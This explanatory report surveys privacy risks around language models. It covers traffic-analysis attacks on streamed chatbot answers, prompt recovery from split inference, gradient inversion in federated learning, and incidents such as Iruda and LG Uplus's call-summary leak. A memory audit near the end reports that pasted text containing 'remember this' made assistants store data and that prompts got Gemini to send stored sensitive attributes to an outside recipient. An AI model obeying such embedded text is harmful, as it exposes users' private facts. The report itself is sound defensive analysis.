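Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that researchers have paid far too much attention to training data. They used GPT-4.1 to classify 1,322 papers on AI privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these papers, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data and 43.6% with exposure of whole conversations through the provider. Only 5.8% dealt with inferring attributes, 2.0% with leakage through assistants and their tools, and 0.2% with gathering scattered public facts about a person.

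The imbalance is real, but the 92% covers two broad categories, and memorisation is only part of them. The first includes differential privacy, unlearning and even some attacks that infer attributes from trained models. The second includes federated learning, computation on encrypted data and processing on the user's device, all of which can keep conversations away from a company that might draw inferences from them. Assistants that answer people's email also did not exist for most of the decade, so researchers could not have studied them then. The count also excludes conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers often publish studies of users.

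A count of papers cannot show which risk causes more harm. That would require data on how often each kind of leak happens and how much it harms people, which Mireshghallah and Li do not have. But they make a good argument that more people are able to infer private facts than to extract memorised text. Extraction takes skill and many queries, and it works only on data that was in the training set, while anyone can paste a stranger's messages into a chatbot and ask where the writer lives.

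They also accept that fine-tuning creates a real memorisation risk, but they do not consider the exact repetition of text that appeared only a few times in a model's initial training data to be one. For users of a general assistant, inference therefore probably deserves a larger share of attention than it has had. An operator that fine-tunes a model on its own customers' calls has to deal with both memorisation and inference.

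## Laboratory attacks on data travelling between devices, networks and models

The models in the experiments above could read the messages, records or recordings they worked from. Someone who taps a Wi-Fi router or runs a mobile network usually cannot read messages on their way to a service, because they are encrypted, but can still see how much data passes and when. Some newer designs split a model across phones and network equipment, which send numbers computed from a message instead of the message itself. Researchers have tested how much an attacker can learn from the amount and timing of traffic, and from these numbers.

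### Packet sizes and timing in chatbot traffic

Chatbots usually stream their answers. As soon as the model has produced a token or a small group of tokens, the service sends it to the user's device, so the text appears while the model is still working. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, makes each piece unreadable on the way but barely changes its length:

$$\text{size}(\text{encrypted}) = \text{size}(\text{original}) + C$$

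$C$ is the same for every piece, so an observer can subtract it to learn roughly how many characters each piece contains. In an example from *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's model splits the legal term "severability" into "sever" and "ability", and the observer learns that the pieces have about five and seven characters. Many words fit that pair of lengths, but far fewer texts fit a sequence of two hundred lengths. Timing gives further clues, because some services generate several predictable tokens at once but harder ones one at a time.

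Weiss and colleagues exploited token lengths in 2024. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), such an attack reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, tried a simpler attack. They tested whether an observer could tell that a conversation was about one chosen topic, in this case whether money laundering is legal. They had a language model phrase the question in 100 ways and sent each phrasing 100 times to 28 models, through the providers' ordinary services. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted answers, trained classifiers on 80 of the phrasings and tested them on the other 20.

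The study assumes a passive observer who can record traffic but cannot decrypt or change it, such as an internet provider, a government agency with access to one, or somebody on the same Wi-Fi. The observer must also know which model the user is talking to and have trained a classifier on that model's traffic. A mobile operator is in this position for every customer who uses a chatbot over its network. (Microsoft's announcement describes the traffic as end-to-end encrypted, but TLS protects it only as far as the chatbot company, which can read everything.)

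McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers by AUPRC. This measure combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, with recall, the share of the topic's conversations that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50% in this test. The best classifier reached at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models and at least 97% on 17. (McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 were above 98%, but their table contradicts this.) Scores were between 82% and 84% on Google's Gemini models and 71% on Amazon's Nova Lite, the hardest model to attack.

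In real traffic, very few conversations would be about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to one target conversation among 10,000 others. If $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the share of other conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + 10{,}000\,f}$$

For 17 models the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall, and for eight of them it was still 100% at 50% recall. For four others it dropped to exactly 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what the formula gives for one false alarm among 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the 11,716. A precision of 100% therefore presumably means that the classifier raised no false alarms on about 2,300 questions, which are too few to support a claim about 10,000. If the true rate were one false alarm in 5,000, precision at 20% recall would be only 9%. McDonald and Bar Or themselves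 advise interpreting the results conservatively.

The choice of topic also made the task easier. All 100 target questions are versions of the same question and get similar answers, while the others range from rainbows to coding courses. An observer looking for conversations about abortion would have to recognise many different questions and distinguish them from the rest of medicine. However, the study used single questions, and a long conversation or several from the same person would give the observer more data. In an extended test on one model, the attack was still improving as the training data grew to about 120,000 conversations.

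### Padding and its gaps

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced defences after the researchers warned them, according to Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025). OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of an answer, and Mistral does something similar. McDonald and Bar Or compared this padding with two alternatives on GPT-4o mini, which had proved unusually hard to defend.

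| Defence | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Longer packets |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger steps |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The padding figures come from live traffic, but the researchers simulated the other two defences by altering recordings. The improvements look small, but Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service no longer practical, and the projections support this. Undefended models with scores between 90% and 94% gave a precision of 2.3% or less at 10% recall, so nearly all the conversations an observer flagged would be false alarms. A more accurate classifier could reduce that proportion. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anybody had used the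 attack outside the laboratory.

Padding by the model's provider may not protect the whole route to the user, however. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. Many other firms buy access to a model and build their own chat window. The provider's padding protects the link to the firm's server, but that server often sends the answer to the customer one token at a time, without padding. A phone company could easily build its customer-service chatbot this way.

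Zhang and colleagues measured the effect using medical and legal questions, with ten topics in each set, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. On a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, their classifier identified the topic 92.0% of the time for medical questions and 89.2% for legal ones. When they used GPT-4o directly through OpenAI's programming interface, which sent about two tokens per packet, accuracy fell to 73.0% for medical questions and 80.7% for legal ones.

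They then used language models to write conversations that would fit the observed traffic, and recovered on average about 70% of the information in each conversation, including both questions and answers. That figure is not a share of the words, and a reconstruction counted as successful if it was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original. The attacker had also collected thousands of conversations with the same application, and the medical questions all asked the model to choose a disease from a list. Customer-service chats are often formulaic too, but a free-form conversation with a chatbot would be harder to reconstruct.

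Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) later extended these attacks to a wider range of targets in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, using 60,000 interactions with ten open models. Given only the encrypted answers to questions absent from its training data, a classifier identified which of six kinds of task was involved, such as summarising or writing code, in 67.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing. These categories are too broad to reveal an illness or a political opinion. But the researchers also identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, and an observer needs to know the model before using the Whisper Leak attack.

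A person's choice of AI agent can itself reveal sensitive information. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an attack called AgentPrint, which identified the agent that produced a stream of traffic with an F1 score of 0.866. If the agent specialises in debt advice, identifying it largely reveals the topic of the conversation. The same paper lists practical obstacles: the observer needs access to the network path, must train a model for each agent and provider, and cannot tell which user or program produced the traffic. The last obstacle is much smaller for a mobile operator, which knows whose connection it is.

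A user can avoid most of the leak by turning off streaming where the service allows it. The complete answer then arrives at once, and its total length reveals much less than the lengths of the separate pieces would.

### Models split between phone and network

Most large models are too big to run on a phone, but sending the whole prompt to a server lets the server's operator read it. Split inference is meant as a compromise. The phone runs the first few layers of the model and sends the result to a more powerful machine, perhaps at the edge of the mobile network near the radio mast, which runs the rest.

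A language model first replaces every token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. It then passes these lists through a stack of processing blocks, each of which turns them into new lists. After $k$ blocks the result is

$$H_k = L_k(\dots L_2(L_1(E(x))))$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $E$ looks up the embeddings and $L_1$ to $L_k$ are the blocks on the phone. $H_k$ is an intermediate representation. It contains one list of numbers for each token of the prompt, often a thousand or more numbers long, and a person could make no sense of it.

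The representation nevertheless has more than enough capacity to encode the original text. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes about 17 bits, while a thousand 16-bit numbers provide 16,000 bits. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) also cites a proof that two different prompts almost never produce the same representation. In principle, the representation therefore determines the prompt, and privacy depends on how hard it is to recover the prompt from the representation.

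Fan and Wang found that the server's operator can easily recover a prompt from the representation the phone sends. They assume the operator runs the service correctly but is curious about the prompts. The operator owns the model and so has a copy of the blocks that run on the phone. Their attack searches for an input that makes those blocks produce the same representation, then converts that input back into tokens. They tested it on ten models with up to 30 billion parameters, with five blocks on the phone, using general questions and real patients' questions to doctors. The attack recovered at least 92% of the tokens on every model, and at least 98% on the six Qwen3 models. Rebuilding a short question sent to an eight-billion-parameter model took about seven minutes on one consumer graphics card.

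Two common defences are adding random noise to the representation and setting its smallest numbers to zero. The table shows the share of tokens that the attack recovered from the patients' questions with the smallest Qwen3 model.

| Defence | Tokens recovered |
|---|---:|
| None | 98.5% |
| Noise, level 0.1 | 90.8% |
| Noise, level 1 | 2.7% |
| Half of the numbers set to zero | 91.2% |
| 70% set to zero | 73.3% |
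| 90% set to zero | 28.9% |

The strongest noise stops the attack on this model but makes the service useless. In one example, a question about why people enjoy horror films received an answer about profitable investments. On a small Falcon3 model, the attack still recovered 68% of the tokens at that noise level. Running more blocks on the phone helps somewhat. When Fan and Wang also set half of the numbers to zero, recovery fell from 99.6% with two blocks to 75.8% with seven. Three quarters of a question to a doctor is usually enough to understand it. Each extra block also uses more of the phone's battery and memory, which split inference was supposed to save.

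PriPert, a more targeted defence, chooses noise that disrupts reconstruction of the prompt as much as possible and the server's output as little as possible. In an example about a horror film, the strongest setting turned the reconstructed prompt into gibberish while the server still gave a sensible answer, although a weaker setting produced a muddled answer. Another approach runs the sensitive steps in a trusted execution environment, so its safety depends on that hardware. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites one such system, SecureInfer, which was 3.7 times as fast as running everything inside the protected area.

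*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns about both a dishonest server operator and anyone who intercepts the representation on its way to the server. The operator is the more serious threat, because ordinary TLS encryption would stop an interceptor from reading the representation. This is a problem for split inference, whose main privacy purpose is to protect the prompt from the operator. Without a defence, a subscriber who uses split inference should assume that the operator can read the prompt.

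### Model updates in federated learning

In federated learning the messages stay on the phone, but a small example shows why the updates it sends out contain information about them. Suppose one layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of parameters $W$. The gradient for that matrix is

$$\nabla W = \delta x^{\top}$$

where $\delta$ describes how the layer's output should change to reduce the loss. If $x = (2, 1)$ and $\delta = (3, -1)$, the gradient is a table with the rows $(6, 3)$ and $(-2, -1)$. Both are multiples of $(2, 1)$, so anybody who sees the table learns the input up to a scaling factor. In a language model, that input represents a token.

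With more than one example, the gradients are added together. If a second example has $x = (1, -1)$ and $\delta = (1, 1)$, the rows of the total are $(7, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$, and neither is a multiple of either input. This is why large batches make recovery harder. Long messages do too, since every token contributes to the total. Larger models make recovery easier, because a layer with thousands of columns can keep the contributions of many more tokens separate than this two-column layer can.

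Many attacks work by searching for a text that would have produced the same update. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the goal as minimising the distance $D$ between the two gradients:

$$\min_{B}\; D\big(\nabla L(B),\, \nabla L(B^{*})\big)$$

Here $B^{*}$ is the phone's real data, $B$ is the attacker's guess and $L$ is the training loss. Early versions of the attack worked better on images than on text, because an attacker can adjust a picture gradually towards the right answer, but not a token. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), a later attack on BERT, an older language model, used a second language model to help recover the text, while one on GPT-2 used what GPT-2 had memorised to find the most likely sentences. The token obfuscation paper describes the results of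 some recent attacks on text as nearly perfect. *SOMP* (2026) reports its biggest improvements over earlier text attacks for long sequences and larger batches, which used to give the most protection.

The attacker is usually the server that collects the updates. *TIGER* (2026) distinguishes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the rules and analyses what it receives, from a malicious one, which sends the phones a manipulated model so that their updates reveal more. Manipulation allows much stronger attacks, but a phone that checks the model may detect it.

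*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 without interfering with training. Earlier single-round attacks had recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even with a manipulated model. With manipulation, the new attack recovered more than 90% of the images in batches of several hundred. Developers should therefore not rely on batch size alone for protection.

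These figures do not transfer directly to a phone keyboard, because the researchers used images and tables, not text, and assumed that a device sends the gradient from a single training step. With the usual averaging method, a phone trains for several steps before it sends anything, which mixes the traces further. However, *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) found that reconstruction could still succeed when the attacker overestimated the number of examples in the batch.

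### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any single phone's update. Before sending, each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose Anna's, Ben's and Carla's phones have the updates 5, 2 and 4. Anna and Ben share the number 70, Anna and Carla share 31, and Ben and Carla share 12. The phones then send:

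- Anna: 5 + 70 + 31 = 106
- Ben: 2 − 70 + 12 = −56
- Carla: 4 − 31 − 12 = −39

The three numbers look meaningless, but they add up to 11, the sum of the true updates. A real system does this for every parameter and has a procedure for phones that disconnect partway through. Traffic increases moderately: Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google, who published the best-known protocol in 2017, reported total traffic of 1.73 times that of unprotected updates for about 1,000 phones and a million parameters. The model loses almost no accuracy, because the random numbers cancel out.

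If the server follows the rules, secure aggregation lets it see only the total of the phones' updates, which resembles an update from one large batch. The server can't tell who contributed what, so even a successfully reconstructed sentence would be anonymous unless its content identified the writer. But the total can still be attacked if the batch is small enough. If 300 phones each contributed one example, the total would resemble a batch of 300, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack works on images at that size when the server manipulates the model. Gboard's rounds, with 6,500 phones each contributing many examples, would be much harder to attack.

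A dishonest server could also register fake phones, let Anna's be the only real one in a round, and subtract the fake updates from the total to recover hers. To prevent this, secure aggregation needs an independent check on who takes part. It also doesn't limit what the finished model memorises, so developers have to add differential privacy for that.

### Eavesdropping on semantic communication

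In semantic communication, the sender's model (the encoder) transmits an intermediate representation, a compact set of features, to the receiver's model (the decoder). In many designs, the features directly set the strength and phase of the radio signal, without the conventional step of turning them into bits. Someone with an antenna nearby then receives a distorted copy:

$$r = Gs + w$$

Here $s$ is the transmitted signal, $G$ describes how the radio path to the eavesdropper changes it, and $w$ is noise.

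How much the eavesdropper can rebuild depends on which parts of the system they have. *Rethinking Secure Semantic Communications in the Age of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the worst case as an eavesdropper who has the receiver's decoder and applies it to the intercepted signal. If the eavesdropper's reception is as good as the intended receiver's, the reconstruction should be about as good too. This could be common, since a phone maker would probably install the same decoder on millions of devices.

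An eavesdropper who has only the encoder must work backwards from it, much as the server does in split inference. *When Eavesdroppers Reason* (2026) studies a former legitimate user in this position, who must estimate the radio path while trying to reconstruct images. An attacker with neither the encoder nor the decoder may still be able to train a substitute decoder. In *Diffusion-aided Task-oriented Semantic Communications with Model Inversion Attack* (2025), the attacker feeds chosen inputs to the transmitter, records the resulting signals and learns to reverse the process.

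A limited search found no comparable figures for how much of a private message such attackers recover, or for how much a defence reduces quality. The designs do indicate why conventional encryption fits badly with semantic communication. It works on bits, and modern versions reject a packet if a single bit is wrong, whereas semantic systems are built to tolerate small errors and still convey the meaning. An operator can convert the features into bits, correct the errors and encrypt the result in the usual way, but then loses some of the efficiency that was the reason for using semantic communication.

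Some researchers therefore protect the features directly. *Shuffling for Semantic Secrecy* (2025) rearranges them in an order that only the sender and receiver know. The receiver can reverse the shuffle exactly, so no information is lost, and even 64 features have about $10^{89}$ possible orders. But if the sender kept the same order for a long time, an attacker might be able to train a decoder to undo it from examples, without trying every order.

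*Leakage-Aware Encrypted Semantic Communication with Key-Conditioned Signal Perturbation* (2026) trains a neural network to do the encrypting, in competition with a simulated eavesdropper. The encrypting network tries to minimise

$$L_{\text{receiver}} - \lambda L_{\text{eavesdropper}}$$

where the first term is the error of the receiver, who has the key, and the second is the error of the eavesdropper, who does not. The weight $\lambda$ sets the price of secrecy. With a high value, the network will accept a worse message for the receiver if that hurts the eavesdropper enough. The paper claims no protection against an attacker who retrains after studying the final defence, which any determined attacker would do. Conventional encryption doesn't depend on such an assumption, so an operator with sensitive traffic would need a very good reason to replace it.

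### The 92% attack on "6G" models

*Pathway to Secure and Trustworthy 6G for LLMs* (Khowaja, Khuwaja and colleagues, 2024) reports a success rate of up to 92% for membership inference against fine-tuned language models. The paper discusses the attack in the context of 6G, but its experiment involved no 6G network, telecom data or interception. It tested RoBERTa and ALBERT, two 2019 language models that are tiny by today's standards, on four public datasets: Yelp reviews, AG's News, SST film reviews, and CoNLL2003, a collection of news text for finding names of people and places.

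The attacker has access to the fine-tuned model and feeds its outputs to a small neural network, which classifies whether a text was in the training data. The 92% in the summary is for finding names in CoNLL2003, but the detailed results give an F1 score of 0.94 for that task. The score for SST was 0.77, the lowest of the four. When the attack network was trained without examples from the dataset under attack, the best score was 0.83.

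The choice of comparison texts makes all these figures hard to interpret. The "members" came from the four datasets and the "non-members" from others, including IMDB film reviews and CoLA, a set of sentences for testing grammar. A classifier could do well by recognising that a news report differs from a grammar exercise, without detecting any memorisation. A proper test would compare news reports the model trained on with similar ones it did not. HUBBLE made this kind of comparison with randomly assigned biographies, and the best attack on those that appeared once in the larger corpus barely beat guessing.

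Das (2024), in *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models*, raises the related objection that many membership attacks assume the attacker knows what kind of data the model trained on. This assumption may be realistic for an operator's model, because anyone can guess that it trained on customer calls. But the 6G study did not test whether an attacker could tell if a particular customer's call was in the training data, which is what an attacker would want to know.

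The defence that Khowaja and colleagues recommend, training for fewer rounds and on less data, is also doubtful. Shorter training reduces memorisation, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on fewer examples increases it.

### Simulations and live networks

The attacks on chatbot traffic are the only ones here that researchers have shown to work on commercial services in use. The other results come from public datasets and simulated connections.

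| Attack | Attacker | Test setting |
|---|---|---|
| Topic from packet sizes (McDonald and Bar Or) | Observer on the network | Live services, the researchers' own questions |
| Conversation from packet sizes (Zhang and colleagues) | Observer with access to the same application | Live DeepSeek and OpenAI models, and two simulated services |
| Kind of task from packet sizes (Pouryousef and colleagues) | Observer on the network | Open models on the researchers' server |
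| Prompt from a split model (Fan and Wang) | Server operator | Published models and questions on one graphics card |
| Training data from updates (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi) | Server operator | Image and table benchmarks |
| Message from semantic features (*Leakage-Aware Encrypted Semantic Communication*) | Radio eavesdropper without the key | Simulated radio channel |
| Membership in "6G" models (Khowaja and colleagues) | User of the model | Public text datasets |

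Even the live tests differ from surveillance of strangers. McDonald and Bar Or recorded the traffic on the cloud computers that sent the questions, where it was clean and complete. An internet provider would see it mixed with other apps' traffic, and on a mobile connection the radio network delays and bundles packets. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer can tell exactly where each conversation begins and ends. They also note that similar attacks for recognising websites have sometimes performed worse in real conditions than in the laboratory.

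The gap between laboratory and real conditions matters less for split models. As long as the connection delivers the data correctly, the server receives the same numbers from the phone in either setting, so Fan and Wang's result should carry over to any real service with the same design and no added protection. The gap matters most for semantic communication, because an eavesdropper's success depends on distance, interference and movement, which a simulation can only approximate.

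A mobile operator could settle much of the uncertainty about chatbot traffic by recruiting volunteers and letting researchers analyse a few weeks of their encrypted connections. The volunteers would have to report which of their conversations concerned the chosen topics. The most useful result would be the number of false alarms in ordinary traffic, which researchers cannot measure from 2,300 Quora questions.

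## Leaks and retained data in deployed services

Laboratory attacks mostly use invented secrets, volunteers or public datasets. A leak in a deployed service exposes people who never agreed to a test, and it can happen without any attacker. A model may repeat text it memorised in training, but the same text can also leak through retrieval from a live database, stored conversations or a faulty setting.

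### Iruda and the KakaoTalk messages

Iruda was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger within a month of its release, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The start-up Scatter Lab built it from private conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app.

Scatter Lab got these messages from users of two of its other apps, Text At and Science of Love, who supplied their KakaoTalk conversations to learn more about their relationships. The conversations also included messages from the other person, who may never have heard of the app.

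According to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, the company trained a model on about 9.4 billion sentences from the messages of some 600,000 users without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties into a response database. Iruda answered each user's message with a sentence from this database, which a real woman had originally written to someone else.

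Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* reports that in January 2021, users of Science of Love complained that their conversations, including real names, seemed to have leaked. Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* reports that phone numbers and addresses also appeared in chats with Iruda. The cause was almost certainly retrieval, because the chatbot copied whole sentences from its database. Even a perfectly private training procedure would not have removed those sentences from the database.

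On 28 April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced that it had found eight violations and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (then about $92,900), or about 15 cents for each person whose messages Scatter Lab had used. In its main finding, on consent, the commission held that people who simply logged in to the two apps could not have expected their messages to end up in a chatbot, even though the privacy policies mentioned "new service development". Scatter Lab had also processed information about users' sex lives without separate consent, kept the data of people who had left, and collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent.

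The commission found a second leak, unrelated to the chatbot's replies. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab had posted AI models on GitHub, a site where developers share code, together with 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences. These contained 22 first names and 34 place names, along with people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. The company had treated the sentences as pseudonymised, but the commission decided that they still included information that could identify people.

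Scatter Lab announced in January 2021 that it would discard both the response database and the trained model once the investigations were over, as Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. More than 300 people had joined a lawsuit by then or soon afterwards, and they asked for the databases to be preserved because they feared that they could not prove the damage without them.

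The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the users on 12 June 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court rejected the company's arguments that the data was sufficiently pseudonymised and that training the chatbot counted as scientific research, which would not have required consent. Awards ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won (about $73 to $290) per person. Lee's (2025) *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* reports that Scatter Lab appealed. A limited search found no decision on the appeal.

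Even the maximum award for 300 people would total only 120 million won, slightly more than the regulator's penalties, while the minimum award for all 600,000 people affected would total 60 billion won. The cost to Scatter Lab therefore depends mostly on how few of them went to court.

The chatbot Iruda returned in October 2022 with a model that generates new sentences, according to Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. The new model no longer copies sentences from a database, but a generative model can memorise its training data, so it needs tests for memorisation that would have been irrelevant to the old design.

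### Call summaries shown to strangers

The case closest to the phone assistants that Deutsche Telekom is introducing also comes from South Korea. The mobile operator LG Uplus offers ixi-O, an AI app that summarises its customers' calls. For nearly fifteen hours from 8 p.m. on 2 December 2025, the app showed 101 users information about 36 other customers' calls, including the number called, the time and a summary of the conversation, according to Asia Economy's *"On-Device AI, Supposedly Secure"*.

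LG Uplus blamed the leak on "a cache configuration error" during a service update (*Call data of 36 users on LG Uplus' AI call app leaked*, 2025). A cache stores data temporarily so that a server doesn't have to fetch or compute it again. If the cache doesn't keep users' data separate, the server can send one customer's data to another. Bizhankook, a Korean business news site, reported that the 101 users who saw the summaries had all just installed or reinstalled the app. The cache error probably explains this, because LG Uplus kept summaries on its server for six months so that customers could restore them after reinstalling, and a new installation would presumably have requested them.

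So the cause was a faulty setting combined with stored data. The model may have summarised every call accurately for the right customer before the server sent the summary to the wrong one. Nothing indicates that the model had memorised anything.

The storage contributed to the leak as much as the setting did. If the server had deleted each summary after delivery, it would have had much less to expose, and summaries kept only on the phone could not have leaked this way. LG Uplus had promoted ixi-O as an on-device service. On 10 December, according to Asia Economy's *LG Uplus*, the company acknowledged that some functions ran through its servers and said it would move every function it could onto the phone. It also pointed out that customers had consented to the six months of storage. But the leak also exposed the numbers of the people they had called and those people's half of the conversation,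 and they may not have been customers.

LG Uplus learned of the leak at about 10 a.m. on 3 December, when a user reported seeing summaries of other people's calls. It notified the regulator 71 hours later.

### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions at work by finding relevant emails and documents and adding them to the model's prompt. A company can label an email confidential and set rules that keep such emails away from Copilot. In January 2026, these rules stopped working for the Drafts and Sent Items folders, and Copilot summarised labelled emails from both. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, the problem came to light on 21 January, and Microsoft attributed it to a code issue. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* reported that a staggered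 fix began on 10 February, so the fault lasted at least twenty days for some customers.

Faulty software let Copilot retrieve the emails from the live mailbox when somebody asked a question. A working permission check at that point would have prevented this, and memorisation was not involved.

Microsoft told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. This is plausible, because the affected emails were ones the user had written. Users mostly received summaries of their own messages, so the harm was narrower than many headlines suggested. But companies use such labels to keep text out of AI systems altogether, and a summary pasted into a new document may lose the label. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* also assumes that Copilot could read whole threads, including emails from other people. Microsoft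 also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is hard to accept because they had no effect on two folders.

### Chatbot conversations behind public links

Some conversations become public because users share them. Mireshghallah and Li report that public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Anyone with such a link can open the stored conversation, and search engines can list the page unless the company prevents it. The conversation is then more public than the user probably expects. For example, if someone sends a friend a link to a chat about a rash, the sender's employer could find it through a search engine.

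The number comes from press coverage, not from xAI. It is a count of conversations, many of them presumably harmless, and does not show how many people could be identified from them.

Anyone who steals a user's password can also read their stored conversations. In the same list of incidents, Mireshghallah and Li mention more than 225,000 OpenAI logins that appeared on criminal markets. A buyer could have this access for as long as the login worked.

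### What five assistants keep

Outsiders cannot inspect an AI company's servers, but they can tell its assistant invented facts and check later which ones it repeats. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did this in *FORGETMENOT*, testing ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 attributes each, ranging from a credit score to a history of self-harm, and opened free accounts for them. As with canaries, they chose unusual values that an assistant was unlikely to guess.

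The researchers used the accounts to ask for everyday help in about 13 conversations per person, mentioning the attributes along the way without asking the assistant to remember anything. They then deleted the chat history, leaving only the assistant's saved memory. They checked the list of memories the service shows users, asked general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute separately. They counted an attribute as stored if it appeared at least once in these checks.

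The first two columns of the table give the share of the 83 attributes. The last two give the share of answers to the separate questions that contained the true value, before and after the researchers also deleted the saved memory.

| Assistant | Stored | Shown in memory list | True answers before deletion | True answers after deletion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
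| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

(The approximate values for Replika follow from the reported averages.)

Claude stored the fewest attributes, 26 of 83, but these included every financial one, such as income, credit score and bank account. It stored no identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and passport numbers. ChatGPT stored 67 attributes, including all the financial ones and nearly all those about health. A low total is therefore poor evidence that an assistant avoids storing sensitive data.

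The memory lists were incomplete. On average, the separate questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the lists did. A ChatGPT user who read the whole list would have found only about half of what the researchers found, and could hardly have deleted the rest entry by entry. The companies do not publish how their memory systems work, so it is unclear where the other facts were.

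In a second test, the accounts pasted in an email or document containing a phrase such as "remember this" and asked for help with the text. The share of attributes that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, and Claude's share rose from 31.3% to 47.0%, with Claude keeping half of the identifiers. Replika's share fell. For at least some assistants, words in pasted text can apparently act as an instruction to store it. People who paste in messages for a summary often include such words, since "remember" is common in emails.

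The results on deletion are the most worrying and the hardest to interpret. The researchers deleted both the history and the saved memory and waited 48 hours. ChatGPT still revealed that one of the invented people had ulcerative colitis and that a work visa had been approved, details it is unlikely to have guessed. But Copilot's results are inconsistent. Deletion barely changed its rate of true answers in the first test, but cut the rate from 33.3% to 1.9% after the pasted texts. Perhaps the deletion had failed or was still in progress in the first test. Two days may be too short, since Mireshghallah and Li report that Google's deletion process can take up to two months. Some of the remaining true answers may also be guesses, since an attribute such as relationship status has few possible values. Repeating the questions after three months would help to distinguish slow deletion from no deletion.

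Jarin and colleagues also connected Gemini to an email account that they had deliberately filled with sensitive material, and used prompts designed to extract the stored facts. Gemini sent 59 of the 83 attributes to an outside recipient at least once, including an operation after a miscarriage, and leaked the requested attribute in 31.9% of attempts. The test shows that such leaks are possible, but it does not measure how often Gemini would disclose a diagnosis unprompted in an ordinary email.

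The audit covered only two invented people, using free accounts and default settings, over two months. Few real users would mention so many sensitive facts in 13 conversations, so the percentages can be used to compare the assistants but do not estimate what share of a real user's sensitive facts a company holds. These memory features are also meant to store facts, and many users want them. The gap between the visible list and the actual memory is a better reason for concern than the totals, because it affects even people who are happy to be remembered.

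### Stored conversations as evidence in court

Retained conversations can also reach people the user never intended, even when the software works correctly. A *Washington Post* review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence in lawsuits and investigations never becomes public.

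In one case, a teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their platforms had contributed to his social media addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a conversation in which he asked the chatbot to explain his father's remark about a million-dollar settlement. His lawyers later settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta. A partner at their firm said the messages had not affected the outcome, but added that a fifteen-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would not tell a therapist. Conversations with chatbots generally lack the legal protection that usually covers conversations with therapists.

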